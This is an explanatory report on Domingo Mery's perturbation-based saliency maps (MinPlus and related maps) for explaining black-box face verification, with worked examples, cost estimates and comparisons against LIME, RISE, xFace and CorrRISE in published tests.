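# Domingo Mery's work on explaining black-box face verification

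## What problem were Mery and Morris trying to solve?

Face verification means deciding whether two face images show the same person, as an automatic border gate does when it compares a traveller with a passport photo. Current systems rely on deep neural networks, which are very accurate but return only a number or a yes-or-no answer, with no indication of which parts of the face produced it. In 2022 Domingo Mery, a computer scientist at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, published two papers on this problem: *On Black-Box Explanation for Face Verification*, written with Morris, and *True Black-Box Explanation in Facial Analysis*. Both describe ways to draw a map over a face image showing which parts influenced the system's output. They treat the system as a black box, meaning a model that accepts inputs and returns readable outputs but whose inner workings are inaccessible.

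### From two photographs to a decision

A verification system starts from two images. The probe is the image to check, such as a photo from the gate's camera, and the reference is the enrolled image on file. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images of the same person. In *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, Knoche and Rigoll (2023) use lists of 512 numbers, computed from face images of 112 by 112 pixels. Mery's own verification experiments use the ArcFace network. Its training method, presented by Deng (2018) in *ArcFace*, adds an angular margin so that the embeddings of different people end up well apart.

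Mery uses unit-length embeddings, in which the squares of the numbers add up to 1. To compare two of them, the system multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is the comparison score. Writing $X$ for the probe, $Y$ for the reference and $f_e$ for the network, the score is

$$s = \langle f_e(X), f_e(Y) \rangle .$$

For unit-length lists, this equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it ranges from −1 to 1, and two identical embeddings score 1.

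Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding had two numbers instead of 512, and that the reference's embedding was (0.6, 0.8). A probe with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A second probe, with the embedding (0.96, −0.28), would score 0.96 × 0.6 − 0.28 × 0.8, or about 0.35. The system declares a match when the score is above a threshold, which Mery set at 0.4 for ArcFace in experiments he published in 2019. At that threshold, only the first probe matches the reference.

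Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on the network. Knoche and Rigoll explain that, on the standard test collections, researchers split the image pairs into ten parts and, for each part, use the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the other nine. They work with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the score, so for them a match is a distance below the threshold. A result is less certain the closer it is to the threshold, but there is no clear rule for converting the gap into a degree of confidence. One network they cite has a distance threshold of about 0.2, which corresponds to a score of about 0.8. A score of 0.75 would therefore be a rejection for that network but well above the threshold for ArcFace at Mery's setting.

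Even a user who sees the score, and not just the verdict, can't tell from it whether the match came from the eyes, the mouth, or a pair of glasses that appears in both photos.

High accuracy does not settle that worry. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. Its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Nobody would have spotted this from the accuracy figure. A face verification system could in principle have the same kind of fault, and its users would have no better way of noticing it.

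### Saliency maps, and who can compute them

Image models are usually explained with a saliency map. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, define it as a matrix the same size as the image, in which each value represents the importance of the corresponding pixel to the model's decision. Software normally displays it as a heat map over the photo, with the important regions in red. The values are hard to obtain, and there are two broad methods for doing so.

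One way is to work backwards through the network. A neural network computes its output in layers, and anyone with the whole network can calculate the gradient, which is how strongly the output depends on each value in each layer. Grad-CAM, probably the best-known method of this kind, takes the activity of a late layer, where each value still corresponds to a location in the image, and weights it by the gradient of the output. Locations with large weighted activity appear bright on the map. Other methods pass importance back from the output, layer by layer, until every input pixel has a share. Researchers call these white-box methods.

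These methods all require access to the network's layers, gradients or weights. Some also require a particular network design. An early relative of Grad-CAM, for example, works only on networks with a certain kind of averaging near the output. A university group that has downloaded an open model has the access it needs, but a customer of a commercial face recognition product can only submit two photos and receive a result, because the vendor keeps the network private. Mery reviewed the existing methods for explaining face recognition and found that all of them assumed access to the layers, except the one he had developed with Morris. Some also required the user to modify the system. For example, xCos is an extra module that has to be built into the verification network.

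The other way is perturbation, which means deliberately changing the input and observing how the output changes. In the toy example above, suppose that covering the eyes in the first probe moves the embedding to (1, 0), and the score drops from 0.96 to 0.6. Covering a patch of forehead lowers the score only to 0.95. One can conclude, without looking inside the network, that the eyes contributed more to this match than the forehead did. Repeating this over the whole face produces a set of drops that form a saliency map.

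This needs the score but no access to the network. If a product returned only "match" or "no match", covering the eyes in the example would not change the output, because the score of 0.6 is still above the threshold of 0.4. Mery therefore assumes a black box that reports its score as well as its decision.

### LIME and RISE

Two general black-box methods already existed when Mery and Morris started, and Mery uses both for comparison. Their inventors designed them for image classifiers (LIME also for text), not specifically for faces.

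LIME is the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, and the name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it treats any model as a black box. For an image, it works like this:

1. A standard algorithm cuts the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. LIME makes many altered copies of the image. In each copy a random selection of the patches stays as it was and the rest turn grey.
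3. The model scores every copy.
4. LIME fits a simple linear model to the results, in which each patch has a weight and the predicted score is the sum of the weights of the visible patches. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit.
5. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. The user limits how many there may be; in their example with Google's Inception network, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed ten.

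The linear model is "local" because it only has to approximate the network for variations on this one image, and it may be quite wrong elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. If the network behaves in a strongly non-linear way even around this one image, no linear model will describe it faithfully. Some behaviour also can't be expressed by any selection of patches. For example, a model that labels every sepia-toned photo "retro" reacts to the colour of the whole picture.

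Two years later came RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected to LIME's superpixels on the ground that the patches may not coincide with the regions the network really uses. They dropped both the patches and the linear model. RISE generates thousands of random masks, multiplies the image by each one so that parts of it go dark, and records the model's score for each masked image. The importance of a pixel is then the average score over the masks that leave that pixel visible. In practice RISE estimates it as a weighted sum of the masks:

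$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a pixel, $I$ the image, $M_i$ the $i$-th of $N$ masks, $f$ the model's score, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ the average share of masks in which a pixel is visible. Take four masks with scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, each hiding half of the image. If the left eye is visible under the first two masks, its importance is (0.7 + 0.6) / (0.5 × 4) = 0.65. A patch of cheek visible under the first and last masks gets 0.45. Four masks are far too few, because other areas visible along with the eye get some of the credit. With thousands of masks, this effect mostly averages out.

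Petsiuk and colleagues make the masks coarse on purpose. They start from a small grid of ones and zeros, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. Masking individual pixels would give an enormous number of possible masks, and tiny scattered changes can distort a network's output in ways that have little to do with what the picture shows.

Such a map can help explain a network's mistakes. In one example, a widely used network reported a cow as well as sheep in a photo of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, which the network may have misidentified because its training data contained few black sheep. In the RISE paper's object recognition tests, RISE matched or beat the other methods tried, including white-box methods, so working without access to a network's internals did not obviously reduce quality. Researchers still use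 RISE as a neutral baseline. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs RISE with 4,000 masks per image as a control because RISE doesn't use a network's internals.

LIME and RISE do not fit face verification as they stand, because they explain the probability of a class ("sheep", "cow"), whereas a verification system compares two images. RISE, at least, is simple enough to adapt. Lu and Ebrahimi mask one face, leave the other unchanged, and use the similarity of the pair as the mask's weight. Randomness is harder to fix. Two runs of LIME or RISE on the same photo draw different patches or masks and can produce different maps. More draws would make the maps more consistent, but each draw requires another call to the model. Mery's methods avoid this randomness by moving the perturbation across the face on a fixed grid.

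### Mery and the two papers of 2022

Mery is a full professor in his university's computer science department and received his doctorate from the Technical University of Berlin in 2000. He has spent much of his career on X-ray testing, such as finding flaws in aluminium castings or weapons in luggage, as well as computer vision more generally and biometrics, the recognition of people by bodily features. His own page lists Bernardita Morris among the undergraduates who have done research with him. More recently, he has applied face recognition to historical archives as a principal investigator of NuestramemorIA, a project that analyses human rights records from the Chilean dictatorship. In NuestramemorIA's September 2026 seminar report, he describes detecting the faces in an archive photo, comparing them with about 3,000 photos in a database and looking for reasonably high similarity scores.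 The procedure works best for well-known people with many pictures on file, such as Salvador Allende and the singer Víctor Jara. NuestramemorIA's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Chile's Historical Memory* reports more than 30 positive identifications by face recognition.

Mery's paper with Morris appeared at WACV 2022, the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision. (dblp lists it at pages 1194 to 1203, but Mery's second paper cites different page numbers.) Here and in later sections, this report relies on Mery's summary in the second paper and on other works that discuss the first. Mery and Morris proposed six saliency maps, for face verification only. Four of them show how the comparison score changes when parts of the face are removed from the full image or added to a black one. The other two are combinations, and one of these, an average of the four called AVG, performed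 best. According to Knoche and Rigoll, Mery and Morris also tried displaying the maps as contours.

Mery presented the second paper in June 2022 at a biometrics workshop of CVPR, a large computer vision conference (workshop proceedings, pages 1596 to 1605). It keeps the idea of removing and adding parts of the face but combines the separate maps differently, in a method called MinPlus. The larger change is in scope, because Mery noticed that the approach does not need two faces, only a function that takes an image and returns a score. That score can also be the probability that a face looks happy, that it wears a mask, or that there is a face at a given spot in the picture. He writes that he believes the method could be used to evaluate commercial off-the-shelf systems. His experiments used ArcFace and other models that researchers can inspect, and he did not test any of the closed commercial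 products that motivated the work.

Mery's underlying question is "how relevant are the parts of a given image to establish the recognition". Because this question is about the model, a correct map may look strange to a person, since the model may depend on things that people would ignore. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a network might detect cows by the grass around them, in which case the correct map would highlight the grass.

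Mery and Morris's question also concerns one image and one score at a time. An earlier approach to explaining face recognition used three images (the probe, another photo of the same person and a photo of somebody else) to find the regions of the probe that most favoured the right person over the wrong one. Lu and Ebrahimi criticise this approach because a real system compares the similarity score of two images with a threshold and doesn't use a third. Mery's version is closer to what the system does in this respect. But Lu and Ebrahimi think a map of the important regions is only part of an explanation, and that a full one should explain why the system scored one pair of faces higher than another.

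## How are the saliency maps computed?

Mery writes the black box as a function of the image $X$:

$$f_x(X) = s .$$

Mery interprets the score $s$ as the probability that the image is or contains a particular thing. Each kind of task needs its own definition of $f_x$.

### Three kinds of score

In face verification, $f_x(X)$ is the comparison score $\langle f_e(X), f_e(Y) \rangle$, with the reference image $Y$ held fixed. This score can be negative, so it is not strictly a probability, but the method only needs a higher score to mean a more likely match. Because $Y$ is fixed, the map describes the probe $X$. A map of the reference requires swapping the two images and repeating the computation.

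Researchers disagree about whether to alter one photo or both. Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, hide the same facial region in both photos to keep the comparison fair. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, alter one photo at a time, as Mery does. They argue that a system may match two unrelated faces once both are partly masked.

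In attribute recognition, the network $f_a$ returns a list with one number per attribute, and the user picks the entry to explain:

$$f_x(X) = f_a(X, k).$$

Mery's example is a model that scores seven expressions (angry, disgust, scared, happy, sad, surprised, neutral). Setting $k = 4$ produces a map for happiness, and setting $k = 6$ for the same photo produces a map for surprise, which will generally be different.

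Detection needs an extra step because a detector returns a list of objects, each with a location, a class and a score. The user fixes a class and a location, and $f_x(X)$ is the score of the listed object that matches both. One can check whether two locations match by dividing the area where their boxes overlap by the total area the boxes cover. If no listed object matches, $f_x(X) = 0$. This score can fall abruptly. For example, if a detector reports a masked face with a score of 0.9, and darkening the mask makes it report an unmasked face in the same place, the score for "masked face" drops from 0.9 to 0.

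### Removing parts of the image

To remove a part, Mery darkens a soft-edged circle centred on the pixel $(i, j)$:

$$X'_{ij} = X \odot (1 - G(\sigma, i, j)).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The Gaussian mask $G$ is an image-sized array of values between 0 and 1 that form a bell-shaped bump around $(i,j)$, and the parameter $\sigma$ sets its width. For a standard Gaussian with a peak of 1, the mask's value at a distance $r$ from the centre is $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$. The centre pixel therefore turns black, a pixel at distance $\sigma$ keeps about 39% of its brightness, and one at $2\sigma$ keeps about 86%.

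Black is an arbitrary fill color. Doh and colleagues compared black, white and random noise on a few pairs of faces and two versions of a face network. Black and white fills produced almost the same maps. Noise changed the maps more, though still modestly.

The single removal map, $H_0^-$, comes from moving the circle across the image on a grid with a step of $d$ pixels. Each time, the circle darkens a fresh copy of the original, and the map records the drop in score:

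$$H_0^-(i,j) = f_x(X) - f_x(X'_{ij}).$$

A large positive value means the score depended on that part. A negative value means the score went up when the part disappeared, so the part counted against the match. Pixels between the grid points stay at 0 for now.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identify 26 explanation methods that work by removing features from a model's input, and several of them use this same subtraction. Its main weakness, they write, is that when several features carry much the same information, removing any one of them may hardly change the output, so the whole group can get almost no credit. The two eyes in a face might be such a pair.

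Accumulated removal, $H_1^-$, tries to get round this by leaving each removed part dark and continuing:

1. Start with the full image, $X_0 = X$, and its score $s_0$.
2. In round $t$, darken each grid position in turn on the current image $X_{t-1}$, and score every result.
3. Keep the version with the lowest score. It becomes $X_t$, with score $s_t$, and the position just darkened is $(i^*, j^*)$.
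4. Record the drop at that position: $H_1^-(i^*,j^*) = s_{t-1} - s_t$.
5. Stop if the drop is no larger than a small number $\theta$, or if the number of rounds has reached a maximum $t_{max}$. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best available step in each round and never undoes an earlier one. Its first round repeats the computation for the single removal map, so the part with the largest drop has the same value in both maps. From the second round on, the drops depend on which parts the search has already removed.

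The formula in step 4 follows Mery's pseudocode, which subtracts the new score from the old one. An equation in his text reverses the order, almost certainly by mistake. The reversed order would make the most important parts negative and cancel them against the other maps. Doh and colleagues, who reuse the greedy procedure, use the same order as the pseudocode.

Mery's paper gives no values for $\sigma$, $d$, $\theta$ or $t_{max}$, although he put the code online. Doh and colleagues give an example in which the removal ends at the seventh step, where the score changes by only 0.009. They work with 13 regions such as eyes, cheeks and forehead, so seven steps cover a good part of the face. Seven steps with small circles on a fine grid would cover much less.

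### Adding parts to a black image

Aggregation runs the experiment in reverse. It starts from a black image $Z$ and reveals one soft-edged circle of the face:

$$X'_{ij} = X \odot G(\sigma, i, j).$$

The single aggregation map, $H_0^+$, records how far the revealed part lifts the score above that of the black image:

$$H_0^+(i,j) = f_x(X'_{ij}) - f_x(Z).$$

This again follows the pseudocode. The corresponding equation in the text leaves out $f_x(Z)$, but that term is the same at every grid point, so omitting it should hardly affect the final map.

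Accumulated aggregation, $H_1^+$, leaves each revealed part in place. In every round it tries all the grid positions, keeps the one that gives the highest score, and records the gain:

$$H_1^+(i^*,j^*) = f_x(X_t) - f_x(X_{t-1}).$$

It stops under the same two conditions as accumulated removal. In the pseudocode, each round's search starts from a best score of 0, which suits probabilities better than comparison scores because a candidate with a negative score can never be selected. An isolated patch of cheek on a black background might well score below 0 against the reference.

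Removal tests whether the model can still verify a face without a given part, and aggregation tests how well it can do so from that part alone. Doh and colleagues compare single removal to the way people process individual facial features, such as the nose, and greedy removal to the way they process relations between features, such as the spacing between the eyes. This is an analogy that they did not test on people.

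### From four maps to one

Mery and Morris's paper already had these four types of map, named $S_0^-$, $S_1^-$, $S_0^+$ and $S_1^+$. The formulas above come from the second paper, and Mery notes that he changed how the four maps are computed. The other two of the original six maps are AVG and SEQ. He describes SEQ only as a sequential combination of $S_0^-$ and $S_0^+$.

AVG smooths each map, scales each one to run from 0 to 1, and then averages the results. MinPlus (short for "minus" and "plus"; *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024) calls it MinusPlus) starts with the average:

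$$\bar H = \frac{H_0^- + H_1^- + H_0^+ + H_1^+}{4}.$$

It then smooths this average with a Gaussian filter, which also fills in the pixels between the grid points, and scales the smoothed map $D$ once:

$$\text{MinPlus} = \frac{D - D_{min}}{D_{max} - D_{min}} .$$

AVG scales each map before averaging, while MinPlus scales only afterwards. Suppose that, after smoothing, the values in the single removal map run from 0 to 0.05 and those in the single aggregation map from 0 to 0.55. AVG stretches both ranges to 0–1, so a drop of 0.05 counts as much as a gain of 0.55. In MinPlus the gain still counts eleven times as much as the drop, which Mery describes as preserving "the original relevance of each saliency map". The order of averaging and smoothing makes no difference, since blurring an average gives the same result as averaging blurred maps.

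The raw numbers are comparable in that all four maps measure changes in the same score, but keeping them means that a map with large values can dominate the result. The greedy maps hold at most one value per round, while the single maps have one at every grid point, so after smoothing the single maps can easily outweigh them. The aggregation maps may also carry too much weight if the network responds erratically to an isolated nose on a black background, which is unlike anything in its training data. Covert and colleagues find some justification for replacing removed features with a fixed value, but only if the features are independent and the model is linear, which they say is rarely true in practice. AVG would limit the influence of any map with large values, so experiments are needed to determine whether MinPlus produces better maps.

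### An example with two parts

Suppose only two parts of a face matter, A and B, which might be the two eyes. In this invented example, the comparison score is 0.70 when both are visible, 0.65 when only one is, and 0.10 when neither is. Assume also that $\theta$ is below 0.05 and that both greedy searches run for two rounds.

Single removal gives each part 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05, which makes both look almost irrelevant, yet hiding both would lower the score by 0.60. Removing one part at a time misses this drop because the other part keeps the score high. Single aggregation gives each part 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55.

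In the greedy maps, A and B tie in the first round, and the pseudocode keeps the one tried first, say A. In accumulated removal, removing A lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.65, and then removing B lowers it to 0.10, so A gets 0.05 and B gets 0.55. In accumulated aggregation, adding A raises the score from 0.10 to 0.65, and then adding B raises it to 0.70, so A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.05.

| Map | Part A | Part B |
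|---|---|---|
| Single removal, $H_0^-$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accumulated removal, $H_1^-$ | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Single aggregation, $H_0^+$ | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Accumulated aggregation, $H_1^+$ | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Average, $\bar H$ | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each greedy map alone gives two identical parts very different values, only because the search tried one before the other. Averaging the maps corrects this by giving A and B 0.30 each, which adds up to the 0.60 they contribute together.

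This average is also the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over all possible orders of joining. Here A adds 0.55 if it joins first and 0.05 if it joins second, so its share is 0.30. Players who always contribute equally receive equal shares, and the shares add up to the total. Covert and colleagues argue that, among ways to summarise a feature's influence, the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation.

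With two parts, the four-map average equals the Shapley value for any set of scores, provided both greedy searches run to the end, because each of a part's two possible contributions appears twice among its four values. With three parts, the two can differ. For example, if three interchangeable parts give a score of 0.70 when all are visible, 0.68 with any two, 0.65 with any one and 0.10 with none, the Shapley value of each is 0.20. The four-map average, with both searches run to the end, is about 0.29 for the parts that the greedy searches take first and last, and 0.16 for the one in between. A real face has many more parts, and they overlap, so MinPlus is not guaranteed in general to give interchangeable parts equal values.

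The stopping rule can make accumulated removal fail even in the two-part case. With $\theta$ at 0.1, the search would stop after the first drop of 0.05 and never reach the drop of 0.55 that follows. B's average would fall to about 0.16, while A's would stay at 0.30. A greedy search with a high $\theta$ is therefore prone to the same failure as single removal.

Aggregation fails in the opposite case, where the network needs both eyes and one eye alone scores no better than a black image. Single aggregation would then give each eye 0, and accumulated aggregation would stop after a first round with no gain, while single removal would give each eye the full 0.60. This is a good reason to combine the two strategies, though Mery says only that all four maps proved important in his experiments.

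### The number of model calls

Every entry in these maps requires at least one call to the model. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, describe 112 by 112 pixels as the traditional image size in face recognition research. A step of 8 pixels on such an image gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 positions. If both greedy searches run for ten rounds, the calls are:

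- 196 for single removal and 196 for single aggregation
- 10 × 196 = 1,960 for accumulated removal, and the same for accumulated aggregation
- a handful for the scores of the original and black images

That makes about 4,300 calls for one map of one photo. The grid and the number of rounds are illustrative. Halving the step to 4 pixels would raise the total to about 17,000.

The greedy maps take nine tenths of the computation. They are also harder to speed up, since a round can't begin until the previous one has finished, whereas all the calls for a single map can run in parallel. Reusing the single maps as the first greedy rounds could save 392 calls.

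MinPlus needs some 4,300 comparisons to explain a single match. CorrRISE, the method of Lu and colleagues, uses 500 random masks per photo by default, roughly a ninth as many. An exact Shapley value for 196 positions would in general require the score of every possible combination of visible parts, about $10^{59}$ of them. A few thousand calls are no great obstacle for a researcher with a local copy of a network, but a customer who paid a vendor for each comparison would have to buy all 4,300.

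### What the final scaling hides

The last step of MinPlus rescales the map so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 1. Suppose the smoothed values for one pair of faces run from 0.01 to 0.31, and those for another pair follow the same pattern but run from 0.001 to 0.031. The two finished maps will be identical, even though parts of the face in the first pair changed the score ten times as much.

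A viewer therefore can't tell from the colours whether the match was strong or weak. Probes that score 0.95 and 0.05 both get a map with a bright red peak, even though ArcFace, at a threshold of 0.4, would accept the first and reject the second. If the score barely responded to anything, the scaling would stretch small accidental fluctuations over the full range of colours, and the map could still look convincing. AVG has the same problem because it scales each of its four maps this way.

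The scaling also loses the zero point. A part that counted against the match has a negative value in the single removal map, and it may still be negative after averaging and smoothing. Because the scaling sets the lowest value to 0, a slightly harmful part in one map can have the same colour as an irrelevant part in another. This matters most for pairs that do not match, where the reader wants to know which parts of the faces differ. Lu and colleagues criticise Mery's approach for ignoring such parts. Their CorrRISE calculates the correlation between each pixel's visibility and the score, and shows positive and negative correlations in separate maps.

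The loss of absolute size is easier to repair. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) describes the same fault in saliency maps generally. When each map has its own scale, the maxima all get the same shade even if their magnitudes differ drastically. The paper proposes dividing a whole set of maps by one shared value, such as the largest value in any of them. Lu and Ebrahimi instead re-weight the maps of a matching and a non-matching pair according to the difference in their similarity scores. With MinPlus, a user could keep the unscaled map $D$ and print its range and the comparison score beside the picture, without further calls to the model.

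## How well do the maps perform when tested?

Nobody knows for certain which parts of a face a deep network relies on, so researchers have no correct map to check a saliency map against. Mery judged his maps mostly by eye. A group in Lausanne later tested them by deleting the pixels ranked highest in each map and checking whether the network still recognised the person.

### Mery's four experiments

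Mery compared MinPlus with LIME, RISE and two variants of his own. RISEgauss is RISE with soft-edged Gaussian masks instead of square ones. LIME-map hides random superpixels, as LIME does, but combines the results into a map as RISE does.

In the verification experiment, ArcFace compared one reference photo with a series of faces that had different expressions, some of them partly covered. Mery left AVG out of the other experiments, partly because he and Morris had designed it for verification only. He preferred MinPlus because its maps covered the relevant part of the face more evenly. This is a weak reason, because the network may well depend on a few small, scattered details.

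The evidence from the next two experiments is also only visual. For expressions, Mery explained the output of a model based on the Xception architecture for happy, surprised, angry and neutral faces from FER-2013, a public collection of expression photos. For face detection, he used the MTCNN network and found that the MinPlus maps were compact and stayed on the faces.

Only the experiment on masked faces has a numerical score. Mery trained YOLOv5s, a small general-purpose object detector, to find faces with no mask, with a correctly worn mask and with an incorrectly worn one. The full dataset had 2,033 images. He then explained the detections of correctly worn masks in 20 test images, and scored each map by its overlap with the box that the detector had drawn around the face:

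1. Pick a threshold and keep only the pixels of the map above it.
2. Calculate the precision, which is the share of the kept pixels that lie inside the box.
3. Calculate the recall, which is the share of the box that the kept pixels cover.
4. Repeat for many thresholds, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. This is the average precision, or AP, and its maximum is 1.

The mean AP was 0.90 for MinPlus, 0.86 for RISEgauss, 0.83 for RISE and 0.67 for LIME-map. MinPlus had the highest score on 12 images, tied for the highest on 3, and scored lower than at least one other method on 5. It scored higher than RISEgauss on 14 images and lower on 3, so its small lead is probably not due to chance. A quarter of the gap between their means comes from a single image, on which MinPlus scored 0.92 and RISEgauss 0.77. Mery gives one score per method and image, although another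 run of RISE could produce a different score.

A high AP means that the map fills the detected box without spilling over. Mery calls this compactness. It differs from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Suppose the box covers 1,000 pixels and the detector's output depends entirely on the 400 pixels that show the mask. A perfectly faithful map would highlight those 400 and reach a recall of only 0.4 before it had to include irrelevant pixels. A program that painted the whole box white without testing the detector would get an AP of 1. The score shows that MinPlus highlights areas of about the right size in the right place, and it can reveal when a map extends into the background, but it can't show which part of the face mattered.

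### Repeatability and running time

Mery also argues that MinPlus is more stable. He ran LIME, RISEgauss and RISE five times each on the same angry face, with 500 random masks per run, and the results differed a lot between runs. MinPlus has no random component, so it returns the same map every time. The random methods took about 3 minutes per run, and MinPlus took 4.5. Mery estimates that averaging enough random runs to get a satisfactory map would take more than 30 minutes.

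The comparison puts RISE at a slight disadvantage, because RISE normally uses thousands of masks. If 500 masks take 3 minutes, about 5,000 would take 30 minutes, and that is a typical number for RISE. But Mery is right that this would take several times as long as MinPlus on his hardware.

If calls to the model take up most of the time, 4.5 minutes corresponds to roughly 750 calls. That is far fewer than the 4,300 in the earlier worked example, so Mery probably used a coarser grid or fewer greedy rounds.

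Stability is useful to anyone who has to show a map to someone else, because two conflicting maps of the same match would be hard to defend. But stability is not evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always highlighted the middle of the picture would be perfectly stable.

### Deletion and insertion

A better test has to involve the network. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two such tests, deletion and insertion, along with RISE. These track the probability of a class as pixels are removed or added. Lu and colleagues adapted them to face verification by tracking accuracy over a collection of image pairs instead.

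The deletion test ranks the pixels of each image by their saliency, masks a growing share of them from the top down, and measures how often the network still gets the pairs right at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, as a percentage. For example, if accuracy stayed at 100% until half the pixels were gone and then fell to 0, the score would be 50. A lower score is better, because it means the map ranked the pixels the network needs near the top. The insertion test starts from a plain image and adds the top-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better.

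Lu and colleagues used only matching pairs for this comparison because some of the methods, including MinPlus, don't map the regions that make two faces differ. The white box that gets a perfect AP would have no advantage in this comparison, since it gives every face pixel the same rank.

These metrics also have problems. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, point out that no metric for visual explanations is universally accepted and that the correct way to perturb an image is unclear. Black squares add sharp edges, which a network may treat as features. Blurring avoids the edges but may not remove the information, since modern networks cope well with blurred images. A drop in accuracy after deletion can therefore come partly from the perturbation itself rather than from the loss of an important feature.

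### MinPlus against xFace

One of the competitors in these tests grew directly out of Mery's work. Knoche and Rigoll write that they follow his idea of treating the network as an input-output function. Their method, xFace, slides square patches of 7, 14 and 28 pixels over the face in steps of 5 pixels, and records how far each patch moves the two embeddings apart. It has three variants:

- Method 1 covers a patch of one photo and averages the effect over all positions of a patch in the other photo.
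- Method 2 leaves the other photo uncovered, as Mery does.
- Method 3 covers the same place in both photos.

xFace has no greedy search and no aggregation on a black background, so it is close to Mery's single removal map with several patch sizes.

Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi of EPFL were the first to score MinPlus and xFace quantitatively, in their paper on CorrRISE. They ran the published code of both methods on ArcFace, with three collections of face pairs: LFW, a standard set of photos from the web; CPLFW, in which the pose differs between the photos; and WebFace-Occ, in which something covers part of the face. MinPlus came second of seven methods on all six measures, behind CorrRISE, and on insertion the gap was small (85.24 against 85.70 on LFW). It beat xFace by at least five points on every measure and also outscored LIME, RISE and two versions of Grad-CAM. In one example, however, the MinPlus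 map of a person wearing a mask failed to exclude the mask.

A later paper from the same group, *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024), reversed the order of the two methods. It introduces FGGB, a white-box method that calculates how each number in the embedding depends on each pixel, then adds up the resulting maps, weighting each by how much its number contributed to the comparison score. The paper compares FGGB with five other methods, including MinPlus (listed as "MinusPlus", citing Mery's second paper).

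This time xFace beat MinPlus on every measure. MinPlus came fifth of six on all of them except CPLFW insertion, where it came last, behind LIME.

A third comparison followed in July 2024, when Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, tested nine methods. xFace again finished well ahead of MinPlus. The scores on LFW were as follows, with deletion first and insertion second:

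| Method | CorrRISE test | FGGB test | July 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinPlus | 29.98 / 85.24 | 29.64 / 83.28 | 29.74 / 83.49 |
| xFace | 35.21 / 79.95 | 25.73 / 86.79 | 25.54 / 87.13 |
| CorrRISE | 23.29 / 85.70 | 24.51 / 86.80 | 23.37 / 87.15 |
| LIME | 38.48 / 78.72 | 35.82 / 80.76 | 35.71 / 80.76 |

On LFW, most of the reversal comes from xFace, whose deletion score improved by more than nine points while MinPlus's hardly changed. On CPLFW, xFace's insertion score rose from 65.69 in the CorrRISE test to 75.27 in the FGGB test, while MinPlus's fell from 75.24 to 69.27.

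The most obvious of several differences between the tests is blurring. In the FGGB test, the group blurred every map with the same Gaussian filter before ranking the pixels, because gradient methods tend to produce scattered points that score badly. The procedure in the CorrRISE paper does not include this step. Blurring should matter less for MinPlus, which is already a smoothed map, and this fits its steady deletion score on LFW. But the July 2024 test also blurred the maps, and RISE's scores on LFW were within one point of those in the CorrRISE test. To explain the difference in xFace's scores, blurring would have to help xFace far more than it helped RISE.

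The two tests may also have used different variants of the methods. For the CorrRISE test, Lu and colleagues write only that they selected the best-performing variants of MinPlus and xFace. In the July 2024 paper, they name the variants as "AVG" for MinPlus and "Method-1" for xFace. If the CorrRISE test used another variant of xFace, that could account for much of xFace's jump.

The name "AVG" is also ambiguous. It could mean the averaged map in the code for Mery's second paper or the older map from his paper with Morris. If it means the older map, the row labelled MinPlus would describe a different method, and there would still be no numerical answer to whether MinPlus improves on AVG.

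The tests also differed in smaller ways. For the FGGB test, the group rewrote the published code to process images in batches on a graphics processor, which can introduce changes. It also used a slightly different version of the ArcFace network. The network is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the July 2024 test went back to the ResNet-50 design of the CorrRISE test and xFace still won. To find the cause, somebody would have to rerun the comparison and change one thing at a time.

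All three tests come from the same group, which designed the verification version of the metrics and was also promoting its own methods. One of its methods has the best score in nearly every column. The group had no obvious stake in the results for MinPlus and xFace, so those results shouldn't be dismissed. But the order of two similar methods can change between the group's papers, so a gap of a few points deserves little weight. In all three tests, MinPlus has a better deletion score than LIME, and CorrRISE beats MinPlus. MinPlus also has a better deletion score than RISE in the two tests that included RISE.

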